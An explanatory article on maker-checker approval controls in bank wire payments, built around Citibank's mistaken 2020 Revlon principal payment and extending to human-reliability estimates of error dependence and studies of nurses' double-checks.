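# Maker-checker failures in bank payment operations

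## How a bank releases a payment and why several people must approve it

Under the maker-checker rule in bank operations, the person who enters a transaction cannot release it, and another person must approve it first. The maker enters the payment and the checker reviews it. Some banks add a third person, the approver, who gives final consent. A procedure with two people is called four-eyes, and one with three is called six-eyes. These counts include the maker, so a six-eyes payment gets only two reviews.

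The rule matters most for wires, which are electronic payments from one bank to another that are hard to reverse once sent. Banks wire an estimated $5.4 trillion a day, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), and a few of the mistakes are enormous. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest on a loan but paid off the full $894 million, even after a "six-eyes" review by three people. Following an ordinary payment through the bank helps explain how reviewers can miss such an error.

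### From the customer's instruction to reconciliation

Suppose a manufacturer wants to pay $2 million to a supplier with an account at another bank. The manufacturer sends its own bank a payment order, perhaps online or by telephone. Orders also come from inside the bank, for example from a department that collects interest from a borrower and passes it on to the lenders.

The bank must first check that the order is genuine. Banks usually do this with code words, calls back to the customer, and corporate resolutions that name the employees who may send orders, according to the *Wholesale Payment Systems Booklet* (2004) from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the body in which US regulators agree on how to inspect banks. A matching signature is not enough, because US commercial law does not treat signature comparison on its own as a security procedure.

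Next the maker enters the order's amount, the supplier's name, the account and the receiving bank into the bank's payment software. The bank also confirms that the manufacturer has enough money or credit. *Payment Systems* (2021), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, calls this check on funds "approval". It is much narrower than the approval a checker gives.

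The order then goes to a second terminal, where a different employee reviews it. In the FFIEC sequence, the bank should release the order to the payment network only after that review. Until then, anyone at the bank who notices a mistake can stop the payment by telling a colleague.

After release, the payment settles, meaning that the money moves between the two banks. Most US wires of this kind travel over Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or over CHIPS, a private network for a small group of large international banks. Fedwire settles each payment individually during the day. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, describes this settlement as "immediate, final, and irrevocable" in *Wire Transfers* (2024), a document for its examiners. Fedwire accepts any amount from $1 to $999,999,999.99, so its limit wouldn't catch most slips, such as the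 maker typing $200 million for the manufacturer's $2 million.

The last step is reconciliation, often on the next day, when staff compare expected with actual movements of money. They call a mismatch a cash break. If the maker mistakenly typed $20 million and the checker approved it, the bank's log of outgoing wires and its statement from the Federal Reserve will both show $20 million, so staff will find no cash break. Only a comparison with the manufacturer's order, or a call from the manufacturer, will reveal the error. The FDIC therefore tells its examiners to look for reconciliation that uses independent sources of information.

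The checker's review is a preventive control, a check made before the bank releases a payment. Reconciliation is a detective control, a check made afterwards to find errors that got through. Banks need both. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a set of guidelines from the international body of central banks and bank supervisors, includes adequate "prevention, detection and response strategies" among the things a bank should examine when it tests its controls. But a detective control can work as intended and still find an error too late to stop the money from leaving the bank.

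### Why a bank can reverse a ledger entry more easily than a wire

How long a bank has to correct a mistaken payment depends on where the money went. If the supplier had kept its account at the manufacturer's bank, the bank would not have needed a wire. It would have made what the FFIEC calls a book transfer, subtracting $2 million from one account in its own records and adding it to another. Because the bank controls both accounts, it can correct a wrong amount by posting a second entry in the opposite direction. The OCC lists such reversals as an ordinary part of reconciliation. A reversal can still cause problems if the supplier has already spent the money.

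Banks keep some internal accounts only for bookkeeping, and entries in them never reach a customer. One example is Citibank's wash account. *Too Complex to Succeed*, a JD Supra commentary on the litigation over Citibank's 2020 payment, quotes the court's description of the account as an internal one for journal entries, which Citibank used partly "to help ensure that money does not leave the bank". A wrong figure in such an account may be embarrassing and a sign of bad controls, but no money has left the bank, so there is none to recover.

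A bank that sends a wire by mistake cannot reverse it alone, because the other half of the transaction is in another bank's ledger. It has to explain the mistake to the receiving bank or the recipient and ask for the money back. The recipient may have spent the money, be insolvent, or believe it has a right to keep it. "Irrevocable" here means that settlement between the banks is final. A court may still decide that the recipient is not entitled to the money and order its return, but that can take years, and the sending bank is without the money until then.

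People should approve a wire before release because a mistake that costs nothing to fix beforehand can cost the whole amount afterward. A ledger mistake, by contrast, costs about the same to fix before or after posting.

### What supervisors require

US guidance has recommended that a second person check payments since at least 2004. In a booklet from that year, the FFIEC advised that, before a payment order goes to the Federal Reserve, "a second staff member should verify it for accuracy and authorization". The FDIC still listed that part of the FFIEC handbook among its references in 2024. The wording is "should", and the FFIEC made allowance for small banks, where one or two people may send wires as a part-time duty and complete separation of duties is hard to achieve. It advised these banks to rotate duties and have officers review certain orders.

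International guidance is more general. The Basel Committee tells banks to practise segregation of duties, which means dividing work so that no one holds two conflicting jobs, such as making payments and checking the record of them. Where jobs do conflict, it looks for dual controls, which it defines as processes with "two or more separate entities (usually persons) operating in concert", or other countermeasures. In its core principles for supervisors, in the version effective from April 2024, the committee also wants different functions to commit the bank, pay away its funds and account for its assets and liabilities. For a loan, one department would agree the terms, another would send the money, and a third would keep the books.

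The same principles use "four-eyes principle" as another term for checks and balances, and list four practices under it: segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. National regulators can make these practices law. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's *Internal Control Framework* repeats the list almost exactly and makes it a minimum requirement for banks.

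Examiners in the United States also check whether a payment really involves two people. The FDIC checklist covers dollar limits for the staff who enter or approve payments, limits on the time of day when staff may enter instructions, and special procedures for new beneficiaries. It also has examiners confirm that nobody authorized to send wires holds more than one set of credentials, because someone with two log-ins could be both maker and checker of the same payment while the software recorded two users.

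The guidance gives little detail on how the second person should check. The FFIEC calls for an "independent employee" at the second terminal, so the checker must be someone other than the maker. It does not specify whether the checker should read the customer's order before looking at the maker's entry, how long a review should take, or what to do about a screen the checker does not understand. A bank could follow the sequence exactly and still get reviews of very different quality from one desk to the next.

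### Two jobs in one approval

The phrase "accuracy and authorization" covers two different jobs. Verification means checking whether the payment is correct, while authorisation means deciding whether to consent to it, which falls to a second person with authority. Most systems record both with a single click, which makes it easy to overlook how different they are.

Authorisation depends on whether the checker is someone other than the maker and whether the checker's limit covers the $2 million payment. Software can check both conditions from a table of users, without any information about the supplier or the order. A checker who clicks without reading therefore authorises the payment just as fully as one who spends ten minutes on it.

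To verify a payment, the checker has to find the manufacturer's order and compare it with the entry, field by field. Even if every field matches, the payment can still be wrong. The manufacturer may have put the wrong amount in its own order, and the bank will then send that amount. Or the entry may look right on the screen, but the software may process it in a way that the maker and checker don't expect. To catch this second kind of error, the checker needs to know how the software behaves, and a senior employee may not know that.

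Banks often have more senior people approve larger payments. This makes good sense as authorisation, because a bank wants someone with more responsibility to consent to a larger risk. But it may do little for verification, since a senior manager who sees a handful of these payments a month could easily know less about the entry screen than the maker does. The Basel Committee seems aware of this, since its principles call for back-office and control staff to have both "sufficient expertise and authority" to act as a check on the business side. Banks can use dollar limits to match approvers' authority to the payment, but they have no equally simple setting for expertise.

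In the court's account of the six-eyes procedure, reproduced by JD Supra, the maker enters the payment information, the checker "reviews and verifies the transaction", and the approver comes last. On paper, the checker is mainly responsible for verifying the payment and the approver for consenting to it. In practice, each may rely on the other, with the approver assuming that the checker has gone through the details and the checker assuming that the approver will notice anything odd.

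### Fraud and honest error

Supervisors give two reasons for the rule, preventing fraud and catching errors, and do not always distinguish between them. The FFIEC justifies verification by "the potential for fraud or errors". The FDIC checklist, in dealing with the separation of those who originate payments from those who approve them, mentions only "fraud or other malfeasance". The Basel Committee warns that conflicting duties may lead people to conceal losses and errors, a concern more about hiding mistakes than making them. Banks also mix the two purposes. Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, explained the rule to Citigroup's customers under the heading of cybersecurity and fraud prevention, but began by arguing that "humans are not perfect".

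The argument for the rule is strong when a fraudster acts alone. A dishonest maker who enters a false payment cannot move the money alone, because a second person must consent, and that person has no share in the theft and a job to lose. The maker therefore needs an accomplice, and asking is dangerous because a colleague who refuses becomes a witness. If the bank rotates duties, the maker may not know whom to ask. If the payment also needs an approver, the maker must corrupt two people, either of whom can expose the plan.

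The argument holds only if the checker reviews payments at least some of the time. A maker who is sure that a colleague approves everything unread needs no accomplice. But the maker has to risk being wrong about that, with the entry recorded under their own log-in, and this risk probably deters many people who would steal if they could do it unseen.

Criminals have still got around the rule by colluding, as at Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned Indian bank that disclosed the fraud in 2018. In 2016, others used stolen credentials to get around it at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. Neither case contradicts the reasoning above, which covers only a person acting alone under their own name.

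This reasoning doesn't apply to honest mistakes, because it assumes that someone knows the payment is wrong. A maker who knows has to hide it, and a colleague who finds out can refuse to go along. A maker who is honestly mistaken has nothing to hide and no need to recruit anyone, and a checker or approver who shares the misunderstanding will consent in good faith. Each extra person makes a conspiracy harder to assemble, but a whole department can come to share a misunderstanding without anyone taking a risk.

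If everyone in the manufacturer's bank believes that the amount field takes cents when it takes dollars, the maker will type 200,000,000 for a $2 million payment. The checker will compare the entry with the order, make the same conversion and find that they match. Even an independent check, made from the original instruction without seeing the maker's entry, would produce the same number. The approver will then consent, and the bank will send $200 million with every approval in order.

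## Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders, August 2020

On August 11, 2020, three people working for Citibank approved a payment that they all misunderstood in the same way. They meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company, but also sent them $893,944,008.52 in outstanding principal. Revlon had provided no money for the principal, which came from Citibank's own funds.

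The fullest account is in Judge Jesse Furman's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), the trial court's ruling in Citibank's suit to get the money back. It draws on emails, screenshots and sworn statements, and the two sides disputed few of the facts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned the judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) but took its account of the payment almost word for word from Furman's ruling.

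### The loan and the exchange

In 2016, Revlon took out a seven-year, $1.8 billion syndicated loan, in which many lenders each held a share. By August 2020 there were 315 lenders, including investment funds and insurance companies. Revlon made its payments to Citibank, the loan's administrative agent, which divided them among the lenders. An administrative agent normally sends lenders only the money it has received from the borrower.

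In the spring of 2020 Revlon was short of cash and raised new financing. The deal gave some lenders the right to exchange their share of the old loan for a share of a new one, which bankers call a "roll-up". A lender with $10 million in the old loan would receive $10 million of the new one and no cash for the principal. The borrower usually pays only the interest that has built up on the old loan up to the day of the exchange.

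The August payment arose from an exchange in which five lenders, all managed by the investment firm Angelo Gordon, were moving from the 2016 loan into another Revlon loan. In theory, Citibank had to pay the five their interest, take them off the list of lenders and reduce the remaining principal slightly.

### Why staff entered a full repayment

Citibank ran the loan on Flexcube, a program for processing loans and sending the resulting wires. Flexcube had no easy way to pay interest only to the lenders involved in an exchange. When other lenders made an exchange in June, paying only them would have required what an internal document called a "very manual process", and Citibank instead paid interest to everyone in that part of the loan. For the August exchange, Revlon agreed to pay interest to all the lenders in the 2016 loan, although most had no part in the exchange and their next interest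 payment was not due until August 28.

Furman found that the easiest way to do this on Flexcube, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the deal as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. This triggered the interest payments that Citibank wanted to make to every lender, but it also generated a principal payment of about $894 million that Citibank did not want to send to anyone. Staff therefore had to direct the principal to Citibank's internal wash account, so that Flexcube would record it as repaid without the money leaving the bank. A colleague outside the team would then rebuild the loan without the five departing lenders.

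This workaround made the error much harder to see. A correct entry had to include a principal payment of $894 million, so a reviewer who saw that figure had no reason to object. The correct and incorrect entries contained the same amounts and differed only in where the principal would go.

The manual process would have carried its own risk of error, and Citibank had an understandable reason to avoid it. But it might not have required anyone to enter the loan's entire principal into a payment screen to pay a few million dollars of interest.

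### Three fields for one instruction

Citibank can process hundreds of wires a day through Flexcube, according to a trial report in the Asia Insurance Post. Nearly all of them go to recipients outside the bank, so Flexcube sends every payment as a wire unless the maker overrides that default. If a payment should stay inside the bank but the maker's override is incomplete, Flexcube sends the money out.

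The override for principal involved three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, each with a box to tick and a space for an account number. Citibank's internal guide, the Fund Sighting Manual, required staff to set "ALL" three to the wash account. The maker ticked only PRINCIPAL and entered the wash account number there. This did not suppress the default, so Flexcube still treated the principal as money to wire to the lenders.

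The maker, the checker and the approver all believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough to keep the principal in the bank. The mistake is understandable, because the team's instruction was to "pay the Principal to the Wash Account" and the PRINCIPAL field accepted an account number. The names FRONT and FUND don't suggest that those fields also control whether principal leaves the bank. The research firm Forrester, in *Why Citi's $500M Mistake Is Really A Design Debt Interest Payment*, described the screen as having many fields, unlabelled icons and no help text.

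The instruction was to send principal to the wash account, and the PRINCIPAL field contained that account's number, so a checker who compared the screen with the instruction would have found that they matched. To find the error, the checker had to compare the screen with the manual or already know how Flexcube would treat the two fields that the maker had skipped.

All three people also belonged to the same team. The approver ran it, and the checker was a manager on it who assigned the job to the maker. A wrong idea about the screen could easily have spread among them long before August 11, through training or from copying a colleague.

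### The afternoon of August 11

At about 4:00 p.m. Eastern time, the team received a message that the exchange was coming and that principal should go to the wash account. The message gave the closing date as August 11 or 12, but a letter from Revlon to Citibank specified August 11. At 4:54 p.m. the team learned that Revlon's interest money had arrived and that they should proceed.

The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian technology company, but handled only Citibank business and had Citibank email addresses. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. The maker entered the payment between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. At around 5:30 the team also sent the lenders notices to expect interest, with no mention of principal.

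The maker finished the entry at 5:45 and emailed the checker that principal was going to the wash account and interest to the "DDA" account, which Citibank used to collect money from customers and pay lenders. The checker reviewed the entry and asked the approver for final consent, with the comment "NOTE: Principal set to Wash and Interest Notice released to Investors." The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

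The checker's comment accurately described the screen, where the PRINCIPAL field was set to the wash account. The approver's reply described where the money would go, and it was wrong. Someone who shared the team's belief about the field would have thought the two meant the same thing. Neither email mentioned FRONT or FUND, so neither gave its reader a reason to ask about them.

The checker then took the last steps to release the payment, and Flexcube displayed a warning that staff called a "stop sign". It read, "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank", and then, "Do you want to continue?" The warning did not show the amount or specify whether the "Funds" were the interest, the principal or both. The checker intended to send interest out of the bank and clicked "YES".

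A correct entry would presumably have produced the same warning, since the interest had to leave the bank anyway, so the checker was confirming something true and intended. The warning appeared on the checker's screen after the approver had consented, so the approver, who had final authority, decided without seeing it.

Shortly after 6:00 p.m., just over 15 minutes after the maker requested approval, the checker emailed the team to confirm that the payment was complete: "Principal set to wash and Interest paid to investors with Invoice." It was about 3:30 in the morning in India, where the checker worked. Tiredness may have contributed to the checker's mistake, but it can hardly explain why an approver in Delaware made the same mistake in the early evening.

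At 6:53 p.m. the maker sent the checker the usual supporting records, including the approval emails and screenshots from Flexcube. Under the heading "Amount Paid", the screenshots showed $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal. The maker saw nothing wrong, believing that Flexcube had "paid" the principal to the wash account. The wires had already gone out, and nobody at Citibank could stop them. But if the maker or the checker had understood the screenshots, the bank could have begun asking for its money back about 14 hours earlier than it did.

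Citibank sent the lenders about $901.7 million, more than 100 times what it intended. Each lender received its exact share of the outstanding principal and interest.

### The next morning

At about 9:00 a.m. on August 12, the checker began a routine review of the previous day's cash breaks. There were many, and some were surprisingly large. The checker soon realised that the principal had gone to the lenders.

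Reconciliation could reveal this error, unlike a simple mistyped amount, because the money did not move as the team had planned. The principal should have gone to an internal account, and Revlon had sent nothing to cover a payment of that size to the lenders.

Even then, the checker did not suspect the entry. At 9:37 the checker emailed the approver that principal "was set to wash" but seemed to have gone out anyway, and asked whether to raise the matter with the technology staff. Banking Dive reported from the trial that the approver's first reaction, in a chat at 9:51, was "Oh my". The approver wanted to know whether the wires had gone to all the lenders and how large the overpayment was. A minute later the approver told the head of Citibank's North American loan operations about the overpayment.

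At 10:26 the approver wrote to technology support that, based on the screen, the team had expected a different result. The email included screenshots that, in the approver's view, showed "boxes checked appropriately for the principal components". The approver then forwarded the email to the rest of the team under the subject line "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work" and warned them that Flexcube would send their payments out of the bank. At 10:46 the maker sent technology support screenshots of the same settings, also as evidence that the entry had been correct.

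These messages are better evidence about the cause than the previous evening's approvals. Someone could have written "Looks good" after studying the screen or after barely glancing at it. By the next morning, the approver knew that about $900 million had gone to the wrong place and had every reason to examine the settings closely, but still thought they were correct. A more careful look at the same screen on August 11 would probably have led to the same approval.

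The approver appears to have sincerely believed that the software was at fault, though employees who had just made an enormous mistake may well have hoped so too. The approver told colleagues that the wash account was unsafe to use, and sent screenshots of the faulty entry to the people best placed to find the fault in it. The employees' later sworn statements are weaker evidence, because each had an interest in presenting the error as a misunderstanding rather than a careless review. But the morning's emails support those statements, and the senders wrote them before they knew what had gone wrong.

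During the day the approver learned that Flexcube had sent out the principal because the maker had not set FRONT and FUND, not because of the kind of system fault the team suspected. According to Banking Dive, the approver later testified, "I was one of the humans responsible for the error". At 1:53 p.m. the approver told the colleagues who dealt with the loan that a "processing error" had sent the full principal to 315 lenders. Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m., nearly five and a half hours after the checker had opened the list of cash breaks. Some lenders returned the money, while others kept it and fought a lawsuit that ended in settlements in December 2022.

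### Human error and the design of the screen

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, attributed the mistake to human error from the start. In August 2020 it told the court that an employee had not manually selected the correct options, according to Bloomberg's *Citigroup Cites $900 Million Human Error. Lenders Are Puzzled*. Banking Dive reported that Citigroup also said colleagues meant to act as a safeguard had missed the error.

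At the trial, the head of North American loan operations called the payment a processing error and not a "fat-finger mistake", the banking term for pressing the wrong key. A second look is more useful against wrong keystrokes, because someone who types $200 million for $2 million will usually recognise the slip when a colleague points to it. The Citibank maker had entered exactly what they meant to enter, so if the checker had asked, "Is principal set to wash?", the maker would have looked again and answered yes.

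Forrester blamed the software, arguing that if three experienced employees agree on what a program will do and it does something else, the program has a design defect that caused the human error. This is a reasonable criticism of a screen that accepted an incomplete override without flagging it as incomplete. But the agreement of three people is weaker evidence of bad design when they all belong to one team, because they could have learned the same wrong procedure from the same source. Three people who had learned it separately from the manual might have got it right.

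Citigroup's remedies addressed more than the conduct of three employees. It was already replacing the software, which dated from the 1990s and had made the bank an anomaly among its large competitors, according to The National's *Citigroup's $900m payment mistake happened during software upgrade*. After the error, it announced "significant, additional controls" until the new system was ready, according to Finextra's *Decades-old software led to Citi's $1 billion transfer headache*. In 2021 it told shareholders that an internal analysis had reinforced the need to upgrade its loan operations, according to Bloomberg's *Citi Says Revlon Debacle Shows Loan Operations Need Overhaul*.

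"Human error" is accurate, since nobody followed the correct procedure in the manual, but it doesn't fully explain why three people missed the problem. They all held the same mistaken belief about the screen, and nothing on the screen corrected it, so adding approvers did not expose the mistake. The tiered approval provided proper authorisation, because three different people took part and a senior manager with the authority to consent did so, but it failed as verification because none of them knew what the entry would do.

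### Where the error was visible

The team had several chances to notice the error before the cash breaks revealed it. The warning showed where the money would go but not the amount, which appeared that evening in screenshots that did not show the destination. A single message stating that $894 million would leave the bank might have stopped the payment, because all three people knew that the principal was supposed to stay.

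| When | What someone could see | Why it looked correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5:15–5:45 p.m., during entry | The maker had set PRINCIPAL to the wash account but had not set FRONT or FUND. | The maker believed that PRINCIPAL alone controlled where the principal went. |
| After 5:45 p.m., during the checker's review | The entry did not follow the manual's instruction to set all three fields. | The entry matched the team's instruction, and the checker shared the maker's belief. |
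| Before release, during the approver's review | The checker's email mentioned only that principal was "set to Wash". | The approver took this to mean that the principal would stay in the bank. |
| At release, on the checker's screen | A warning stated that funds would leave the bank. | The checker expected the interest to leave, and the warning gave no amount. |
| 6:53 p.m., in the supporting records | Screenshots listed $894 million in principal under "Amount Paid". | The maker thought that this meant a payment to the wash account. |
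| The next morning, after the cash breaks | Screenshots of the entry still showed the incomplete override. | The team thought that the settings were right and that Flexcube had malfunctioned. |

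## When a second check is independent of the first

Two people reviewed the Revlon payment after the maker entered it, and the second caught nothing the first had missed. A second review is useful only to the extent that it catches errors the first missed. Banks and safety engineers call a good second check "independent", but the word has two meanings, and a check can meet one without meeting the other.

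Two reviews are statistically independent if one person's miss does not make the other's more likely. Suppose the checker and the approver each miss 10% of wrong amounts. The reviews are independent if the approver also misses 10% of the wrong amounts that got past the checker, but not if the approver misses half of them.

A check is informationally independent if the second person works from the original instruction without seeing the first person's result. For the manufacturer's $2 million payment, the checker would read the order, write down the amount and the account, and only then look at the maker's entry. A check is primed if the checker has already seen or heard the maker's result.

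A bank can arrange informational independence by changing who sees what and when. Statistical independence is harder to arrange directly, but informational independence helps produce it. Suppose the maker misreads a smudged 3 in the account number as an 8. A checker with the maker's 8 on the screen will probably look at the smudge and see an 8 too. If the checker reads the order before seeing the maker's entry, the error gets through only if the checker makes the same misreading unprompted, which is rare for random slips. If the checker reads the number differently, the two versions won't match, and someone will look again.

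A maker and a checker who read the same smudged payment instruction may still both misread it. Swain and Guttmann (1980) discuss a similar problem with a tax return in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft guide written for the US nuclear regulator. A taxpayer who checks a column of figures by adding it the same way again will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up is better, but the taxpayer may still misread a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8 both times. Waiting a day and starting afresh makes the second calculation practically independent of the first, but the taxpayer will probably still interpret an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way.

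Two employees who learned a job from the same colleague may be no better at correcting each other's interpretations than one person checking their own work. Swain and Guttmann call this common-cause dependence: one influence, such as an expectation or a level of skill, affects both tasks. In direct dependence, the outcome of one task affects the other, as when the maker's entry influences the checker. They did not find the distinction very useful for estimating error rates. It matters more to a bank designing a review, because hiding the maker's entry reduces direct dependence but does not affect the common causes.

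### The arithmetic of a shared belief

Suppose the maker has entered a payment wrongly, and each reviewer independently misses 10% of such errors. Two reviewers would then let through 1% of them, and three would let through 0.1%. Each extra reviewer would catch 90% of the errors that the others missed, but would catch fewer if a common cause made the reviewers miss the same errors.

Now suppose that 5% of the errors rest on a mistaken belief that the maker and all the reviewers share. No reviewer will catch these, however carefully they look, because the entry matches what they believe is correct. Each reviewer still independently misses 10% of the other errors. With *k* reviewers, the proportion of all errors that get through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^*k*.

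| Reviewers after the maker | Errors missed, no shared belief | Errors missed, 5% from a shared belief | Share of those misses due to the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

The third reviewer now reduces the share of errors missed only from 5.95% to 5.1%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 5%. Correcting the belief would help much more. If better training cut the errors that rest on shared beliefs from 5% to 1%, two reviewers would miss about 2% of all errors, fewer than even ten reviewers would miss without the training.

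Reviewers are good at catching ordinary slips, so the errors that remain after several reviews are mostly ones everyone thought were correct. A bank that studied only its worst failures might conclude that its staff rarely mistype amounts and often misunderstand their software, when the opposite was true.

The checks in this example can be fully independent in the informational sense, since the reviewers may never have seen one another's work, but they are not statistically independent. The first reviewer misses 14.5% of errors and the first two both miss 5.95%, so about 41% of the errors that get past the first reviewer also get past the second. The example is simplified. In a real department, a belief may be common without being universal, so each new reviewer would have some chance of not holding it.

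Swain and Guttmann give an engineering example with the same structure. A technician uses one set of test equipment to calibrate three instruments. If the technician had a separate 1-in-100 chance of getting each instrument wrong, all three would be wrong once in a million times. But the technician may also set up the test equipment incorrectly, with an estimated chance of 1 in 100, and that makes all three wrong together. Having to adjust one instrument would not seem unusual, but Swain and Guttmann estimate that having to adjust a second would lead the technician to recheck the equipment nine times in ten. All three instruments would still end up wrong about once in 1,000 times, a thousand times as often as if the mistakes were independent.

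### Putting a number on dependence

The handbook's method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), lets engineers include dependence in such estimates. The analyst starts with *N*, the probability that the second person would fail if the first had no influence on them. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the probability that the second person fails when the first has failed. The table shows these probabilities for two people who would each fail 10% of the time on their own.

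| Level of dependence | Equation | Second person fails, given that the first did | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The equations give figures 5% of the way from *N* to certainty for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. The 14.5% for low dependence matches a single reviewer's miss rate in the shared-belief example because both figures come from 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1. Dependence between maker and checker that an engineer would call low can therefore be enough to stop further reviewers from helping much, if its cause is a belief that they all share.

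To choose a level of dependence, the analyst considers how close the two tasks are in time and place and how similar the people are in status, training and responsibility. Swain and Guttmann thought complete dependence between two people was unusual, and zero dependence even rarer. A maker, checker and approver from one team who handle the same entry within an hour would presumably rate well above low dependence.

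The percentages are guesses that Swain and Guttmann chose because they gave believable answers, after rejecting a scheme that put low dependence at about 25%. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the values have no documented technical basis, although engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park have begun to replace them with measurements of students operating a simplified nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates of dependence ranged from 20% to 100% of the way to certain failure.

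Those estimates all exceed THERP's moderate level, but they are very rough. Each is based on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. The list omits pairs that never failed together, which probably makes dependence look stronger than it was. The same student performed both actions in each pair, so the results concern people repeating their own errors, and colleagues checking each other may do better.

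### Estimates for one person checking another

Swain and Guttmann also estimated how often a checker misses an error in someone else's work. For routine checks with a checklist or written procedure, they estimated 10%, with a range of 5% to 50%. Without written materials, the estimate rises to 20% and the top of the range to 90%. For a special, one-off check, they estimated 5%. Their lowest estimate, 1%, is for a hands-on check, such as taking a measurement. They attributed the low rate to the checker's active involvement, but a checker who takes a fresh measurement is also using information that is independent of the first person's work.

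They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who had found between 30% and 90% of defects. The 10% figure is therefore reasonable as an illustration but poor for predicting what a bank's checkers will miss.

For a second checker of routine work, they assumed high dependence and a miss rate of 50%, and they advised analysts to give no credit for any checker after that. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, 5% will remain after two checks, and the estimate stays at 5% however many more checkers are added. The equations alone would give lower estimates for longer chains. Each equation accounts only for dependence on the person immediately before, so every additional highly dependent checker would roughly halve the remaining misses.

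This cut-off produces almost the same result as the shared-belief example, which also levels off at 5%, but the match is a coincidence. Swain and Guttmann's reasoning was instead that later checkers would not expect to find anything and might see the job as "make-work".

Lack of effort cannot be the whole explanation, however. Swain and Guttmann cite an experiment in which experienced inspectors from an electronics factory knew they were being studied and treated the task as a challenge. They found 45% of the defects in the first inspection, about 15% more in each of the next two, and essentially nothing new after the sixth. If each inspection had given every remaining defect an independent 45% chance of being found, the first three would have found about 83% of the defects instead of about 75%. Some defects were probably hard for anyone to see, which is enough to make inspectors miss the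 same ones even if they share no beliefs and never speak to each other.

### How a check becomes primed

Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where the procedure required an independent check whenever an assembler tightened a certain part. The assembler used a torque wrench with a built-in meter. An inspector had to look up the correct torque in a separate set of procedures, watch over the assembler's shoulder and confirm the reading.

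In practice, the assembler called over an inspector who was a friend, and who asked, "What's the torque supposed to be?" The assembler told him, then watched the inspector's face instead of the meter while tightening the part. After a while the inspector said it was fine. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a proper check would have caught 90% of wrong settings. They gave this check no credit, and warned that an analyst who assumed the 90% would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten.

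The inspector asked the assembler for the required torque to save a trip to the manual. If the assembler had misread it, the inspector would have checked the wrench against the same wrong number. Maker-checker software can have this effect without anyone asking a question, if it opens the checker's review with the maker's completed entry.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals provide better evidence than factory anecdotes, because nurses often have to check each other's work before giving a patient a drug, and researchers can watch them do it. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. For each dose, the observers recorded whether the double-check was independent, primed, incomplete or absent. A reviewer who did not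 know how each dose had been checked then compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 of these (1%) and a primed check for 92.5%. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the difference could easily have been chance. The potential severity of the errors showed no clear improvement either. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

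The study is good evidence that a hospital can have almost perfect compliance and hardly any independent checks. It is weaker evidence that primed checks are useless. Nurses skipped or cut short so few required checks that the comparison group had only 231 doses, and the results are consistent with a moderate benefit. The study also included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether they work.

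The results were more encouraging for another 1,577 doses, for which the hospital left double-checking optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, and the errors tended to be less serious. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a particular doubt and tells the colleague what it is. But because nurses chose which doses to double-check, those doses may have differed from the others in ways the researchers' statistical adjustments did not capture.

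*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, a 2019 article by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, attributes the weak evidence for double-checking to the way people do it rather than to the practice itself. The article responds to a review that covered 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. ISMP objected that most of the studies had not separated independent from primed checks. Two studies of good quality described their checks as independent, and by ISMP's account both found fewer errors with a second check.

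One of those two was a randomised experiment with simulated patients. Pairs of nurses were better than single nurses at noticing a wrong vial and, by a smaller margin, a wrong dose for the patient's weight. In some cases, however, a more experienced second nurse talked an inexperienced colleague out of a correct suspicion.

ISMP read the research somewhat generously. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same earlier review and credits only one of its good-quality studies with a significant reduction in errors. A defender of double-checking could also use ISMP's argument to explain away any disappointing result by saying that the checks weren't truly independent. Testing the claim requires comparing error rates after independent and primed checks, which ISMP acknowledged none of the 13 studies had done. Westbrook and colleagues recorded which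 checks were independent but saw too few of them to make the comparison. The case for independence therefore rests mostly on the reasoning about how errors spread, which seems sound, and on a few studies that compared two people with one.

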